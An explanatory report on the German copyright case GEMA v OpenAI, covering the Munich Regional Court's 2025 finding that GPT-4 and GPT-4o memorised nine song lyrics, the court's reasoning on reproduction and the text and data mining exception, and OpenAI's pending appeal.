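# OpenAI's appeal against the Munich ruling for GEMA on song lyrics in ChatGPT

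## The lawsuit, the ruling and the appeal

GEMA v OpenAI is a German copyright case about song lyrics in ChatGPT, a chatbot made by the American company OpenAI. The claimant, GEMA, is the collecting society that licenses music and lyrics in Germany. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court (Landgericht München I, or LG München I) ruled that two OpenAI companies had infringed copyright in the lyrics of nine German songs. The court found unlawful copying both in the language models GPT-4 and GPT-4o and in ChatGPT's answers to users. It rejected GEMA's claim that ChatGPT had violated songwriters' personality rights by attributing garbled versions of their lyrics to them.

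OpenAI appealed in early December 2025 (Hitz, 2026, *The Show is Over (for the Time Being)*), and the case went to the Munich Higher Regional Court (Oberlandesgericht München). The appeal was still pending on 31 July 2026, according to the German music magazine laut.de (*KI-Urteil*, 2026). Bavaria's public case-law database, which includes the text of the ruling, lists the appeal under docket number 6 U 3662/25 e and leaves the decision date blank. Neither source gives a hearing date. The Regional Court's ruling therefore still appears to be the only judgment in the case as of December 2026.

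The case matters outside the music trade because the court ruled on the model as well as on its answers. If a trained model is a copy of texts from its training data, the company running it needs a licence or a statutory exception for those texts, even if no user ever asks for them. GEMA called the suit Europe's first major court case on the use of protected works by providers of generative AI in *Europe's first AI policy lawsuit*. American music publishers had sued the AI company Anthropic over song lyrics in October 2023, so the GEMA suit cannot be the first worldwide against an AI provider over unlicensed music, although Klos (2025) wrote in *Munich hears first ever case over licences for generative AI* that it reportedly was.

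### GEMA, the OpenAI companies and the nine songs

A songwriter cannot negotiate with every radio station, concert hall and streaming service that uses a song, so writers and publishers transfer rights in their works to a collecting society. The society sells licences at published rates and passes the income on to its members. GEMA does this for composers, lyricists and music publishers, and has more than 100,000 members, according to AFP's *German music body wins copyright case against OpenAI* (2025). It also offers a licence for AI companies. In court, it denied that its suit was abusive or that it meant to force through a particular licensing model.

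For this case GEMA did not rely on its standard contracts alone. In late 2024 it signed special agreements with the lyricists and publishers of the nine songs, so that no doubt could remain about its right to sue. The agreements refer to the standard contracts, transfer exclusive rights in the lyrics to GEMA and authorise it to enforce the writers' personal rights as well. The Regional Court describes them in its judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), which also identifies the songs and their lyricists:

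| Song | Title in English | Lyrics by |
|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos" | Breathless | Kristina Bach |
| "36 Grad" | 36 Degrees | Thomas Eckart, Inga Humpe, Peter Plate, Ulf Leo Sommer |
| "Bochum" | Bochum (a city in the Ruhr) | Herbert Grönemeyer |
| "Männer" | Men | Herbert Grönemeyer |
| "Über den Wolken" | Above the Clouds | Reinhard Mey |
| "Junge" | Boy | Jan Vetter |
| "Es schneit" | It's Snowing | Rolf Zuckowski |
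| "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei" | In the Christmas Bakery | Rolf Zuckowski |
| "Wie schön, dass du geboren bist" | How Lovely That You Were Born | Rolf Zuckowski |

Most Germans could sing a line or two from several of these songs. Their fame is relevant to the technical dispute because a language model is more likely to repeat a text that appeared many times in its training data.

The defendants are OpenAI Ireland Ltd and the American company OpenAI LLC, which Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* identifies by name. The American company ran ChatGPT for German users from its launch on 30 November 2022. On 14 December 2023 the Irish company took over the service for the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), but the American company continued to offer the iPhone and iPad app in Germany. The chatbot and its models run on servers in several places in the Economic Area,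 including one in Germany. Copyright is territorial, so the location of a copy helps determine which country's law applies, and a server in Germany gives a German court a strong basis for applying German law.

### How a language model learns and writes

German judgments usually set out the undisputed facts first, then each side's contested claims. The Regional Court put its account of how language models work among the undisputed facts. OpenAI's complaint that the court misunderstood the technology is therefore mostly about the conclusions the court drew from the mechanics described below, and only partly about the mechanics themselves.

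Training begins with a very large collection of text, much of it from public websites. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each distinct token a fixed number. Each token then receives a vector, a list of numbers that places it in a space of many dimensions, where tokens with related meanings or uses tend to lie close together. The training algorithm, not an engineer, sets these positions.

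The model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units with connections between them. Each connection has a number, called its weight, that determines how strongly one unit affects the next. In the main phase of training, the model predicts the next token in many passages. After each round, the algorithm compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the weights slightly to make the real continuation more probable. After this phase, the weights (also known as parameters) hold what the model has learned.

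A second phase turns the predictor into an assistant. OpenAI trains the model on selected prompts, each paired with an ideal answer. Human reviewers also compare different answers to typical prompts, judging them on qualities such as clarity, relevance and politeness. These steps adjust the weights again.

When a user types a question, the model splits it into tokens as before. It adds each token's meaning vector to a vector for the token's position in the sentence, so that word order counts. A mechanism called attention then computes how much each token should influence the processing of the others, and the result passes through the network's many layers. The court noted that researchers do not yet fully understand exactly what each layer contributes.

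At the end stands a raw score, or logit, for each token that could come next. A formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. With *z* for a token's score and *T* for a setting known as temperature, the probability of token *i* is:

*p*(*i*) = exp(*z*(*i*) / *T*) ÷ the sum of exp(*z*(*j*) / *T*) over all candidate tokens *j*

Suppose the model is choosing among only three tokens, with scores of 5, 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 94%, 5% and 2%. At a temperature of 2, they become 74%, 16% and 10%, so the less likely tokens are chosen more often and the text varies more. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the highest-scoring token.

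Choosing a token from these probabilities is called decoding. One common method, top-k sampling, keeps only a fixed number of the most likely tokens and draws one at random in proportion to its probability. The draw depends on a random number generator, which produces the same series of numbers whenever it starts from the same value, called the seed. The system adds the chosen token to the text, runs the text through the model again and picks another token, until the answer is complete. Developers who use the model through OpenAI's programming interface can set the temperature themselves and request the probabilities that the model assigned to tokens before temperature and sampling were applied.

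Asking the same question twice can therefore produce different wording, even though the weights have not changed. GEMA and OpenAI drew opposite conclusions from this, and much of the technical argument is about whether the randomness is part of the model or comes after it.

The parties also agreed that the nine lyrics were in the training data of OpenAI's models and that, at least in individual cases, a suitable prompt leads to an answer that matches a training text in whole or in part. Researchers call this regurgitation. According to the court, it can happen, for example, when a sequence of tokens occurred in training in a particularly stable or frequent form, perhaps because many websites carried it. Famous lyrics fit that description closely, so what is true of them may not apply to a text that appeared once on an obscure page. Nobody has yet found a way to rule out such answers for every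 kind of user input.

GEMA and OpenAI agree that a model has memorised a training text if someone can recover the text, or a substantial part of it, from the model. GEMA takes memorisation to mean that the text is stored in the model, which OpenAI rejects.

### German copyright and EU law

The Regional Court applied the German Copyright Act (Urheberrechtsgesetz), but the provisions that decide the case come from European Union directives, which have harmonised much of copyright law. A directive sets a required result, and each member state writes it into its own statutes. National judges have to read those statutes in line with the directive, and where the directive's meaning is unclear they can put a question to the Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg. The answer, called a preliminary ruling, binds the court that asked, and courts in other member states follow it too.

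The central provision in this case is section 16 of the German Copyright Act, which gives authors control over reproduction, the legal term for copying. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that it implements Article 2 of the EU's 2001 copyright directive. Section 19a covers making a work available to the public, which means offering it so that people can access it when and where they choose. This right also comes from the 2001 directive.

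Copying without the rightsholder's consent is lawful only if a specific exception permits it. European law has no open-ended defence like American fair use, under which judges weigh the purpose and effects of a use case by case. OpenAI relied mainly on the text and data mining exception in section 44b of the German Act, which implements Article 4 of a second EU copyright directive, from 2019. The exception permits copying works for automated analysis unless the rightsholder has opted out by reserving the right to such use. Section 60d, which benefits research organisations, has no opt-out. This helps explain why OpenAI stressed in court that its parent company began as a non-profit and conducts scientific research.

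The dispute over GPT-4's weights is therefore fundamentally about EU law. Whether a model contains a reproduction depends on what "reproduction" means in the 2001 directive, and a judge in Paris or Warsaw would have to interpret the same text. The Regional Court decided the question without first referring it to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. Hitz expects that the case could still end up there.

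GEMA lost its claim under the general right of personality, which German courts developed from the constitution and which protects, among other things, a person's standing in public and professional life. GEMA argued that crediting songwriters with lines they never wrote amounts to a false statement of fact about them. According to Hitz, the court did not regard the altered lyrics as a serious intrusion into the writers' social sphere. OpenAI's success on this point does not help it on copyright, since the same altered lyrics could still infringe as copies.

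### From the opt-out to the ruling

The dispute developed over some years. Most of the dates below come from LG München I's judgment, but the suit's filing date comes from CMS's *Germany* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15–17 May 2022 | GEMA's general meeting changes the contract with its members so that GEMA can declare an opt-out on their behalf |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT |
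| 2023 | GEMA's terms for music on the internet oblige its licensees to declare an opt-out as well |
| 19 December 2023 | GEMA writes to OpenAI's parent company and points to the opt-out on its website |
| 6 November 2024 | GEMA's lawyers send the defendants a formal warning letter |
| 13 November 2024 | GEMA files suit |
| 30 April 2025 | OpenAI withdraws GPT-4 from ChatGPT in Germany |
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI presents GPT-5 |
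| 18 September 2025 | GEMA amends its claims in writing |
| 29 September 2025 | The Regional Court hears the case |
| 11 November 2025 | The Regional Court gives its ruling |
| Early December 2025 | OpenAI appeals |

Only a rights holder can declare an opt-out, so GEMA changed its contract in 2022 to get its members' authority before declaring one for its whole repertoire. This was half a year before ChatGPT existed. The letter of December 2023 cannot have affected the original training of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, regardless of whether the earlier notice on GEMA's website had legal force.

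GEMA sued OpenAI only a week after sending it a warning letter. In Germany, a copyright owner is expected to send such a letter before going to court. It demands that the recipient stop the infringement and promise not to repeat it, and gives the recipient a chance to settle. GEMA probably did not expect to settle a dispute over whether a language model contains song lyrics in so short a time.

The case came before the court's 42nd civil chamber, which specialises in copyright (PwC Deutschland, *LG München*, 2025). German judges often open a hearing with their provisional view of the case, as this chamber did on 29 September 2025. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Munich Regional I Court preliminarily indicates OpenAI liable for copyright infringement* (2025) relays a report by Florian Mueller of the legal news site AI Fray that the presiding judge, Elke Schwager, "left no doubt" that the panel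 considered OpenAI liable. It also cites the lawyer Marcus von Welser, according to whom the judges already took the view that processes in a large language model can amount to reproduction. At the hearing, GEMA adjusted the wording of its claims once more, following the chamber's guidance. The ruling came six weeks later and broadly followed the chamber's provisional view.

By then GPT-5 had been out for three months, so the two models in the suit were no longer OpenAI's newest, and Germans could no longer use GPT-4 in ChatGPT. The suit still had a purpose, because under German law withdrawing a product does not normally remove the danger that an infringement will recur, and damages cover past infringement in any case.

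### The appeal and OpenAI's statements

OpenAI appealed in 2025, although some accounts date the appeal to April 2026. On 10 December 2025, the regulatory news service MLex reported that OpenAI was appealing (Hersey and Westphal, 2025, *OpenAI challenges AI copyright ruling in Germany that backed rightsholders*). Hitz wrote on 5 February 2026 that the company had filed in early December. The docket number, 6 U 3662/25 e, confirms the year, because the U marks a civil appeal and the 25 stands for 2025, when the Higher Regional Court registered the case.

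It is less clear what, if anything, happened in April. In Germany, an appellant files a notice of appeal first and the written grounds later, and courts often extend the deadline for the grounds. An April date might refer to the filing of the grounds, but this is conjecture.

OpenAI first responded publicly when the court issued the ruling. "We disagree with the ruling and are considering next steps," the company said in the statement printed in JUVE Patent's *Open AI must pay GEMA licence fee for ChatGPT*. It added that the decision concerned "a limited set of lyrics" and did not affect the millions of people, businesses and developers in Germany who use its technology every day. It also said it respected creators' rights and was in productive talks with many organisations about how they, too, could benefit.

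A month later, OpenAI's emphasis had changed. *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization'* (Preiss and Hersey, 2025) reported on 12 December that, in early indications of its grounds, OpenAI stressed the ruling's significance for Germany and the EU as well as for itself. The two positions are in tension, though each has some merit. The November statement, meant for customers, addressed the court's prohibition, which covers nine lyrics. The appeal has to address the court's reasoning that a model can be a copy of texts from its training data, which would apply to any protected work that somebody can recover from any model.

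Senior OpenAI staff told MLex that the company would focus its appeal on the finding of memorisation and set aside the problem of infringing answers from earlier versions of ChatGPT (Hersey, 2025, *OpenAI to focus on 'memorization' in appeal against Munich court copyright ruling*). These were the company's reported intentions in December 2025, and the written grounds may be broader.

Contesting the finding against the model's weights makes commercial sense. A company can try to block infringing answers with filters, and it can retire an old model, but it has no comparable remedy for a finding against the weights. OpenAI told the Regional Court that, at the present state of research, nobody can make a trained model unlearn a particular text. If the finding stands, a company with an affected model will need a licence, an applicable exception or a new model trained without the text.

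The Regional Court has meanwhile decided a second AI case largely in GEMA's favour, this one against Suno, a company whose software generates music. "Atemlos" was again in dispute, as one of six songs. That ruling, which laut.de reported on 31 July 2026, is not final either.

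## GEMA's case and the court's finding that the models contain the lyrics

GEMA had to prove that nine song lyrics are in GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but it could not look inside either model. ChatGPT users have no direct access to the models' weights, and nobody could read a lyric in them because they are only numbers. GEMA's lawyers therefore questioned ChatGPT and inferred from its answers that the models contain the lyrics. The Regional Court accepted this inference as a finding of fact. It then ruled, as a matter of law, that a model is a copy of a lyric if people can recover the lyric from it in this way.

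### The questions GEMA put to ChatGPT

For each song GEMA submitted screenshots of one conversation. According to LG München I, the lawyers used these prompts, here translated from German:

- What are the lyrics of [title]?
- Who wrote the lyrics?
- What is the chorus of [title]?
- Please also give me the first verse.
- Please also give me the second verse.

Apart from the title, none of them supplies any words of the song.

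Using several accounts, GEMA's lawyers put the questions to ChatGPT running on GPT-4 and to custom agents running on GPT-4o. A custom agent is a version of ChatGPT that a paying customer sets up with standing instructions. The lawyers gave their agents the role of a lyrics expert and wrote in the instructions that the chatbot knows all the lyrics artists have written and can reproduce them correctly and completely.

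They also switched off online search in the agents. An agent with search could have copied the lyrics from a website, in which case its answer would not have shown that the model contained them. The court recorded that ChatGPT did not search the web for any of the answers in evidence. The court did not specify in the text of the judgment which of the two models gave which answer, although its order covers both.

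GEMA then ran a second series of queries on the same songs. Some repeated the earlier questions, while in others GEMA asked for a song's guitar chords and, if ChatGPT gave only the chords, then asked for the lyrics. These queries later helped GEMA show that ChatGPT output the lyrics more than once.

All nine answers in the first series departed from the original somewhere, and the amount of correct text varied a good deal. The court described the results as follows (the word counts for "Über den Wolken" and "Es schneit" are approximate):

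| Song | Original text in the answer | Departures |
|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos", "Bochum", "Junge", "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei", "Wie schön, dass du geboren bist" | So much of each lyric that the court had no doubt it was recognisable | Some changes to the text |
| "Über den Wolken" | First verse and chorus, about 75 words | Further text was invented |
| "Es schneit" | Chorus, about 35 words, given three times | Punctuation and the spelling of one word varied; the verses were invented |
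| "36 Grad" | Chorus, 25 words | The first verse was invented |
| "Männer" | First four lines of the first verse, 15 words | Further text was invented |

In *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*, published on TechnoLlama, the copyright scholar Andres Guadamuz called ChatGPT's answers "decidedly underwhelming". That is fair for "Männer", where ChatGPT got 15 words right and made up the rest. However, the passages he measures all come from the four songs with partial results. GEMA's factual case is much stronger for the other five, where the court found that the answers reproduced most of the lyrics.

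### From the answers to the weights

German civil judges weigh all the evidence freely and decide whether they are convinced that a disputed fact is true. On this standard, the chamber was convinced that the lyrics are in the models. It began with computer science research showing that training data can remain in a model and be extracted. According to the court, memorisation occurs mainly in large models and is thought to affect mainly texts that recur in the training data.

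The court described two ways to detect memorisation. If the training data are known, they can be compared with the model's answers to simple prompts, and a long enough match indicates memorisation. If the data are unknown, researchers measure the perplexity and entropy of the model's output. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under the model, on average per token, and entropy measures how widely the model's probabilities are spread over the possible next tokens. Both tend to be low when a model repeats memorised text.

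In this case the court considered the comparison sufficient, and its reasoning has three steps:

1. OpenAI did not dispute that the nine lyrics were in the training data.
2. Very simple prompts returned the lyrics in clearly recognisable form.
3. The lyrics are too long and too complex for the match to be a coincidence.

A rough calculation shows how strong the last step is. Suppose a model with no trace of a song could still guess every next word correctly half the time, which is generous. It would produce the 25-word chorus of "36 Grad" about once in 34 million attempts and the 15 words of "Männer" about once in 33,000. Even 33,000 is far more attempts than a law firm would make by hand. This also weakens OpenAI's objection that GEMA had tested its prompts repeatedly, because repetition affects how typical the answers are but cannot explain where the words came from.

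Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde*, a critique of the ruling, describes the GPT-4o results as "targeted regurgitation under engineered conditions". An average user would probably not set up an agent with an expert role, so the criticism is relevant to how often ChatGPT gives out lyrics. It is less relevant to whether the model contains them, because an instruction to behave as an expert may make a chatbot more willing to answer but includes none of the words that GEMA received. The court based its reasoning on the simplicity of the questions and did not discuss the expert role separately at this point.

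In finding that the models contain the lyrics, the court relied on the undisputed presence of the lyrics in the training data. If a developer denied having used a work, the rightsholder would have to prove more than GEMA did, perhaps with measurements of perplexity and entropy. Two published summaries misstate the basis of the finding. One of them, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025), says that comparing the lyrics with the answers convinced the court "even without knowledge of the specific training data".

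The comparison of texts fully convinced the court that the models contain the lyrics, so it did not need to decide whether prima facie evidence also supported that finding. The Swiss data law site datenrecht.ch nevertheless presents the finding as one of prima facie evidence. Under that doctrine, a German court may infer a fact from the typical course of events, and the other side can defeat the inference by showing a serious possibility that things happened differently. GEMA argued that when a system takes in information and later gives out the same information, one can normally assume that the system stored it. OpenAI answered that no such rule of experience exists.

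The court's finding is weak on how much of each lyric the models contain. The court defined memorisation as a complete transfer of training data into the parameters, and in discussing the text and data mining exception it said that the models had taken over the lyrics completely. Yet for four songs, the answers in the table contain only part of the original. In its ruling on infringement, the court held more carefully that OpenAI had reproduced the works "in whole or in part", which the evidence supports. This is enough for GEMA, because copyright protects part of a work if that part is original in itself, and the court found that the passages from all four songs meet this test.

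### OpenAI's riddle

OpenAI tried to show that a determined user can make a chatbot produce almost any text, including text it does not contain. OpenAI's lawyers wrote a riddle with 13 tasks, each with a one-word answer, and asked ChatGPT to join the answers into a sentence, in lower case and without comment.

The tasks included giving another word for "without breath", multiplying six by six, giving the surname (also an ordinary German word) of Manuel, the goalkeeper in Germany's 2014 World Cup team, and giving the common name of an electrical device that moves air with rotor blades. Together, the answers formed two lines from the chorus of "Atemlos", each followed by words from the chorus of "36 Grad".

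The court agreed with OpenAI that users can provoke ChatGPT into producing lyrics, but it took OpenAI's riddle as support for GEMA. Someone who had never heard either song could solve all 13 tasks, because the clues determine every word and the order of the tasks determines the sentence. The lawyers who wrote the riddle therefore had to know the lyrics first. In GEMA's prompts, the user gave a title, so the lyrics had to come from somewhere other than the user. The court compared these prompts with the riddle and found them "far removed" from provocation and OpenAI's accusation implausible.

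The riddle is an extreme example and does not settle every intermediate case, such as a user typing in the first half of a verse and asking for the second. The court did not have to decide whether that would be provocation, because GEMA had not done it. It added that a simple prompt is only a means of proof, since a memorised lyric is in the model whether or not anyone uses a simple prompt to ask for it.

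### GEMA's account of the technology and what the court adopted

GEMA's explanation of how the models work goes further than the ruling. It starts by distinguishing the model from the chatbot. GEMA argued that once training ends, the weights are fixed and the model is a static mathematical function, which always computes the same next-token probabilities for the same input. Outputs vary only because of decoding, which GEMA regarded as a separate step after the model. OpenAI chose to add randomness at that step and could switch it off with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token.

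GEMA maintained that the models contain all nine lyrics completely and unaltered, and that decoding caused the omissions and inventions in the answers. It also argued that randomness in decoding hardly affects memorised text, because the probability of each correct token is often close to 100%, so mainly the introductory and closing remarks would vary. GEMA said that in this respect the chatbots work like a database.

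Small differences in the probabilities greatly affect how often a passage is reproduced exactly. If every token in a passage of 100 tokens has a probability of 99.9%, sampling returns the passage without error about 90% of the time. At 99% per token, this falls to 37%. An early error can also lead to more, since each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next one. GEMA's theory can therefore explain why a model that has memorised the whole text gives garbled answers, but a model that has memorised the chorus but not the verses could give the same answers. Token probabilities, which OpenAI's programming interface can supply, could help to distinguish the two, but the court did not rely on any such measurements for the nine songs.

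The court adopted little of this theory. It did not decide whether decoding is part of the model, which OpenAI disputed, or whether a model's output is deterministic, and it did not find that the chatbots work like a database. The court considered it enough for a reproduction that a model can use the statistical information from its training to generate probable sequences of tokens that recognisably reproduce the lyrics. The first half of this test comes almost word for word from OpenAI's own description of its technology. OpenAI had said that the model can "merely" generate statistically probable sequences, but the court omitted "merely" and added that the sequences recognisably reproduce the lyrics.

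GEMA also claimed, in answer to OpenAI's objection that a ban would be disproportionate, that memorisation affects at least 1% of the training data and is therefore more than marginal. The court rejected OpenAI's objection on other grounds and made no finding about the percentage. The ruling establishes memorisation only for nine very well-known lyrics.

This restraint may help GEMA on appeal. If OpenAI persuaded the Higher Regional Court that the models' output is not deterministic, or that memorisation affects far less than 1% of the data, it would refute GEMA's pleadings but not the Regional Court's reasons for its ruling.

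### Why the court treats a memorised text as a copy

Neither German nor EU legislation fully defines reproduction. German courts follow the Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest civil court, which defines it as any physical fixation of a work that can make the work perceptible to the human senses, directly or indirectly. The Regional Court divided this definition into two requirements, fixation and perceptibility, and read both broadly. Article 2 of the 2001 directive covers direct and indirect, temporary and permanent copies "by any means and in any form", and one of the directive's aims is a high level of protection for authors.

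Earlier judgments had already interpreted reproduction broadly. The court pointed out that a reproduction can be a scan of a printed book, a thumbnail of a picture or a compressed music file. In a case about football broadcasts, the EU Court of Justice had even included fragments of a work that exist only briefly in a satellite decoder's memory and on a television screen.

On fixation, OpenAI mainly argued that the weights contain no text, only the numerical result of training on all the data together. The court replied that the law is technology-neutral, so fixation can take the form of "mere probability values". It compared the model to an MP3 file. Software makes an MP3 by removing the parts of a recording that people cannot hear and compressing the rest. The file lacks some of the original data but is undoubtedly a copy of the music.

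In a second comparison, the court likened the model, in which no particular place belongs to a particular song, to a progressive JPEG. An ordinary JPEG stores a picture section by section. A progressive JPEG stores a coarse version of the whole picture first and adds detail in later passes, so the information about any one spot is scattered through the file. The court took the example from an article by the scholars Pesch and Böhme and reasoned that a lyric broken up into parameters is likewise still fixed, because all the parameters are in the model.

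MP3 shows that a copy may lose information, and the progressive JPEG shows that its parts may be scattered. However, both formats store one work in one file and come with a fixed procedure for recovering it, whereas a language model uses the same weights for everything it has learned and needs a prompt. The comparisons therefore remove two objections to calling the model a copy, but do not by themselves prove that it is one. The court based that conclusion on the fact that ChatGPT had returned the lyrics.

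OpenAI also argued that a copy requires an identifiable set of data that embodies the lyrics, as with every earlier storage technology. Some legal writers derive such a requirement from the case law of the EU Court of Justice, including a 2018 judgment that refused copyright protection for the taste of a cheese spread because nobody can identify a taste precisely and objectively. The Regional Court considered that judgment irrelevant because it concerns what qualifies as a work, and nobody doubts that the nine lyrics do. The court saw no need to identify a distinct data record inside the model to decide the separate question of whether someone has copied a work.

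The court could therefore leave open how memorisation works in detail. It considered it enough that the lyrics are in the model in a way that allows the model to reproduce them, whether this is described as storing, copying or, as OpenAI preferred, parameters that reflect patterns learned from the whole training set. This makes the ruling less dependent on a particular theory of neural networks. However, the court inferred fixation from the model's behaviour without a finding on the internal mechanism, and OpenAI's appeal is likely to challenge that inference.

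The court more readily found the second requirement, perceptibility, to be met. The law accepts indirect perception through technical equipment, which is why a phone's memory card can hold a copy of a song. Here, a user could perceive the lyrics by entering a simple prompt into a chatbot on a device with a screen. OpenAI wanted the court to require a fixation that allows repeated playback, as described in the second paragraph of section 16. The court replied that GEMA's second series of queries would meet even this condition. In any case, it said, the legislature had added the paragraph in 1965 only to make clear that records, tapes and films count as copies.

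The court went further than the evidence required, adding that a reproduction may exist even if perceiving the work takes special knowledge, such as full access to the model's parameters. It acknowledged that a leading commentary on the German Copyright Act takes the opposite view. If the court is right, filters that stop ChatGPT from giving out lyrics would not remove the copy, and the copy would still infringe even if only OpenAI's engineers could extract the lyrics.

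### Assembling the data, training and using the model

To locate the copying, the court divided the life of a model into three phases. It followed an article by the legal scholar Spindler and a 2024 judgment of the Hamburg Regional Court on LAION, an organisation that assembled a dataset for AI training:

1. Assembling the data: a developer extracts the material and converts it into a machine-readable format.
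2. Training: software analyses the material and forms the model's parameters.
3. Use: people enter prompts and the model generates answers.

GEMA's claim about copies in the model concerns training. The court expressly noted that the copies a developer makes when assembling the data were not in dispute, but it still gave its view of them. It said the text and data mining exception applies in principle to AI training and covers the copies needed to prepare the data, but not lyrics that end up in the parameters. CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* places the memorised copies after training, whereas the court said they were created during training. Both descriptions are understandable, because the copies arise during training and remain in the model afterwards.

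Many summaries omit this distinction. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich*, the court held that using copyrighted lyrics to train generative AI without a licence violates German copyright law. According to Wolters Kluwer's critique, the court also ruled that feeding the lyrics into the training data was itself an act of reproduction. The headnotes printed above the judgment may have contributed to the confusion. One states that the exception covers copies made while preparing the data but not those made during training, without mentioning that the court was concerned with memorised works. The headnotes are marked as editorial, so the chamber did not write them.

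Keller (2025), in *GEMA v OpenAI: Memory is Fragile. Garbage Lasts Forever*, more accurately reads the court as accepting that the exception applies to training, provided that the training does not lead to memorisation. This condition may be hard to meet in practice. The court wrote that if current technology does not let developers prevent memorisation, the exception does not cover training on protected works. Guadamuz objects that memorisation can but does not always occur, and suspects that the court did not have accurate literature on the subject. The ruling is therefore narrower than a ban on unlicensed training, but it may have much the same effect on a developer that cannot show its model is free of memorised works.

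In its later case against the music generator Suno, GEMA also challenged the copying of songs for training. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* reports that the same court ruled that Suno's model had memorised the songs and that this was reproduction, again relying on relatively simple prompts. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) says the court also repeated the JPEG and MP3 comparisons. The court separately found that Suno had infringed copyright by copying the songs for training in the United States, and that it had obtained them from YouTube by circumventing download restrictions. The judgment against OpenAI contains no comparable finding about how the company collected the nine lyrics.

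## OpenAI's case that the ruling misunderstands how models work

OpenAI accepts that the nine lyrics were in its training data and that ChatGPT sometimes gives answers that match training text. It argues that the court drew a false conclusion from these facts, because a model that can produce a text does not necessarily contain it.

OpenAI has apparently not published its grounds of appeal. The best guide to them is the technical objections it raised before the Regional Court (LG München I), which the court summarises in its judgment. That summary may be incomplete because the court issued two secrecy orders during the proceedings, in June and September 2025. GEMA asked the court to lift the secrecy.

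Some of OpenAI's objections concern facts, such as how GEMA obtained a particular answer, and others concern law, such as what counts as a copy. A German appeal court normally accepts the first court's findings of fact unless it has specific reasons to doubt them, but it decides questions of law for itself. OpenAI can therefore challenge the ruling more freely on law than on fact.

### Patterns from the whole data set

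OpenAI mainly argues that a model learns from its training data as a whole, and that its weights reflect relationships among all the tokens in that data. It concedes that each lyric helped shape the weights, but says that every other text did too, and that no weight or group of weights represents any single text. OpenAI adds that a model can give correct facts simply as a result of statistical training on a great deal of text. For example, it can answer that Munich is in Bavaria without containing a copy of any page about Munich.

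A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London accepted a similar description of the image generator Stable Diffusion, in a case the photo agency Getty Images had brought against its developer, Stability AI. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) quotes the court's finding that such models "learn the statistics of patterns" and do not store their training data. The court also noted that the training images took up about 220 terabytes and the weights 3.44 gigabytes, a ratio of roughly 64,000 to 1, so the weights could not hold all the images.

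This capacity argument is the most concrete support for OpenAI's general account of how models work, though the Munich judgment does not list it among the company's pleadings. It shows only that a model cannot hold all of its training data. The nine lyrics would fit into perhaps 20 kilobytes, so a model could hold them all and still consist almost entirely of general patterns.

The Regional Court did not reject OpenAI's description. It held that training can both extract patterns from the data and retain particular texts. The factual part of the dispute is fairly small. OpenAI would have to explain how general patterns of German could lead a model to the exact words of one chorus. The larger part is the legal question of whether information spread over the weights can be a copy.

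### No identifiable record of a lyric

OpenAI objects that, unlike in every earlier storage technology, no identifiable record in a model embodies a lyric. This is a real difference. A phone's owner can delete one song without affecting the others, whereas OpenAI says that nobody can make a trained model unlearn a single text. But this also helps GEMA, because if nobody can remove a lyric's influence from the weights, the influence is still there.

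The court did not require a separable record of the lyrics and added that their fixation in the model was in any case identifiable with sufficient precision and objectivity. It left open whether anyone could isolate the data belonging to a lyric, so the dispute on this point is purely legal.

### Probabilities that arise only with a prompt

GEMA had located the lyrics in the probabilities that lead from one token to the next. OpenAI replied that a model contains no such probabilities until somebody uses it. They arise step by step while the model processes a prompt. For a passage of *n* tokens, the calculation is:

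*P*(passage | prompt) = *p*(token 1 | prompt) × *p*(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × … × *p*(token *n* | prompt, tokens 1 to *n* − 1)

The vertical bar means "given". Every factor on the right depends on the prompt, so the passage has no probability without one, and a different prompt gives a different probability. OpenAI concluded that the user's input is always decisive for the answer. On this view, a word sequence cannot already be fixed in the model, because it has no probability until the user enters a prompt.

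OpenAI is right about the mathematics, but the weights determine what the formula yields for any given prompt, including a plain request for the chorus of "36 Grad". The legal scholar Sesing-Wagenpfeil, whom the court cites, speaks of a sufficiently strong predisposition in the model towards a path representing the protected sequence of words. The court agreed in substance and held that fixation as probabilities is enough. This too is a legal dispute, over whether a copy must exist independently of the request that makes it perceptible.

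OpenAI also rejected GEMA's description of a static model followed by a separate step of random selection. It said its technology has no decoding algorithm after the model. It added that the models behind ChatGPT have no setting for always choosing the most probable token, because doing so can trap a model in repetition. If the randomness is part of the model, GEMA can no longer argue that the model itself always produces the same result.

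These are questions of fact, and OpenAI's position is hard to reconcile with the undisputed fact that API users can set the temperature to 0. The court had little reason to resolve the point. Random selection can make a lyric appear less often, but it cannot supply the words, because a random number generator contains no information about songs.

OpenAI also denied that the weights stay fixed after training. It said it adjusts them repeatedly, partly to stop its models from generating training text. That may well be true, but GEMA's lawyers still received lyrics when they prompted the models OpenAI was offering to customers, which included any adjustments it had made by then.

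### A database and an independent author

OpenAI said that a model is not a searchable database of its training texts. ChatGPT's answers in evidence partly support this. A database normally returns the stored record or nothing, but ChatGPT returned a correct chorus of "36 Grad" followed by an invented verse. OpenAI could win this point without weakening the ruling, because the ruling does not adopt GEMA's comparison with a database.

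OpenAI used the same account of how a model writes to support a defence established for human authors, under which two people who independently write the same text do not infringe each other's copyright. It called ChatGPT's answers an independent and original generation "of its own kind" and argued that the standards for coincidental matches between human authors do not fit them.

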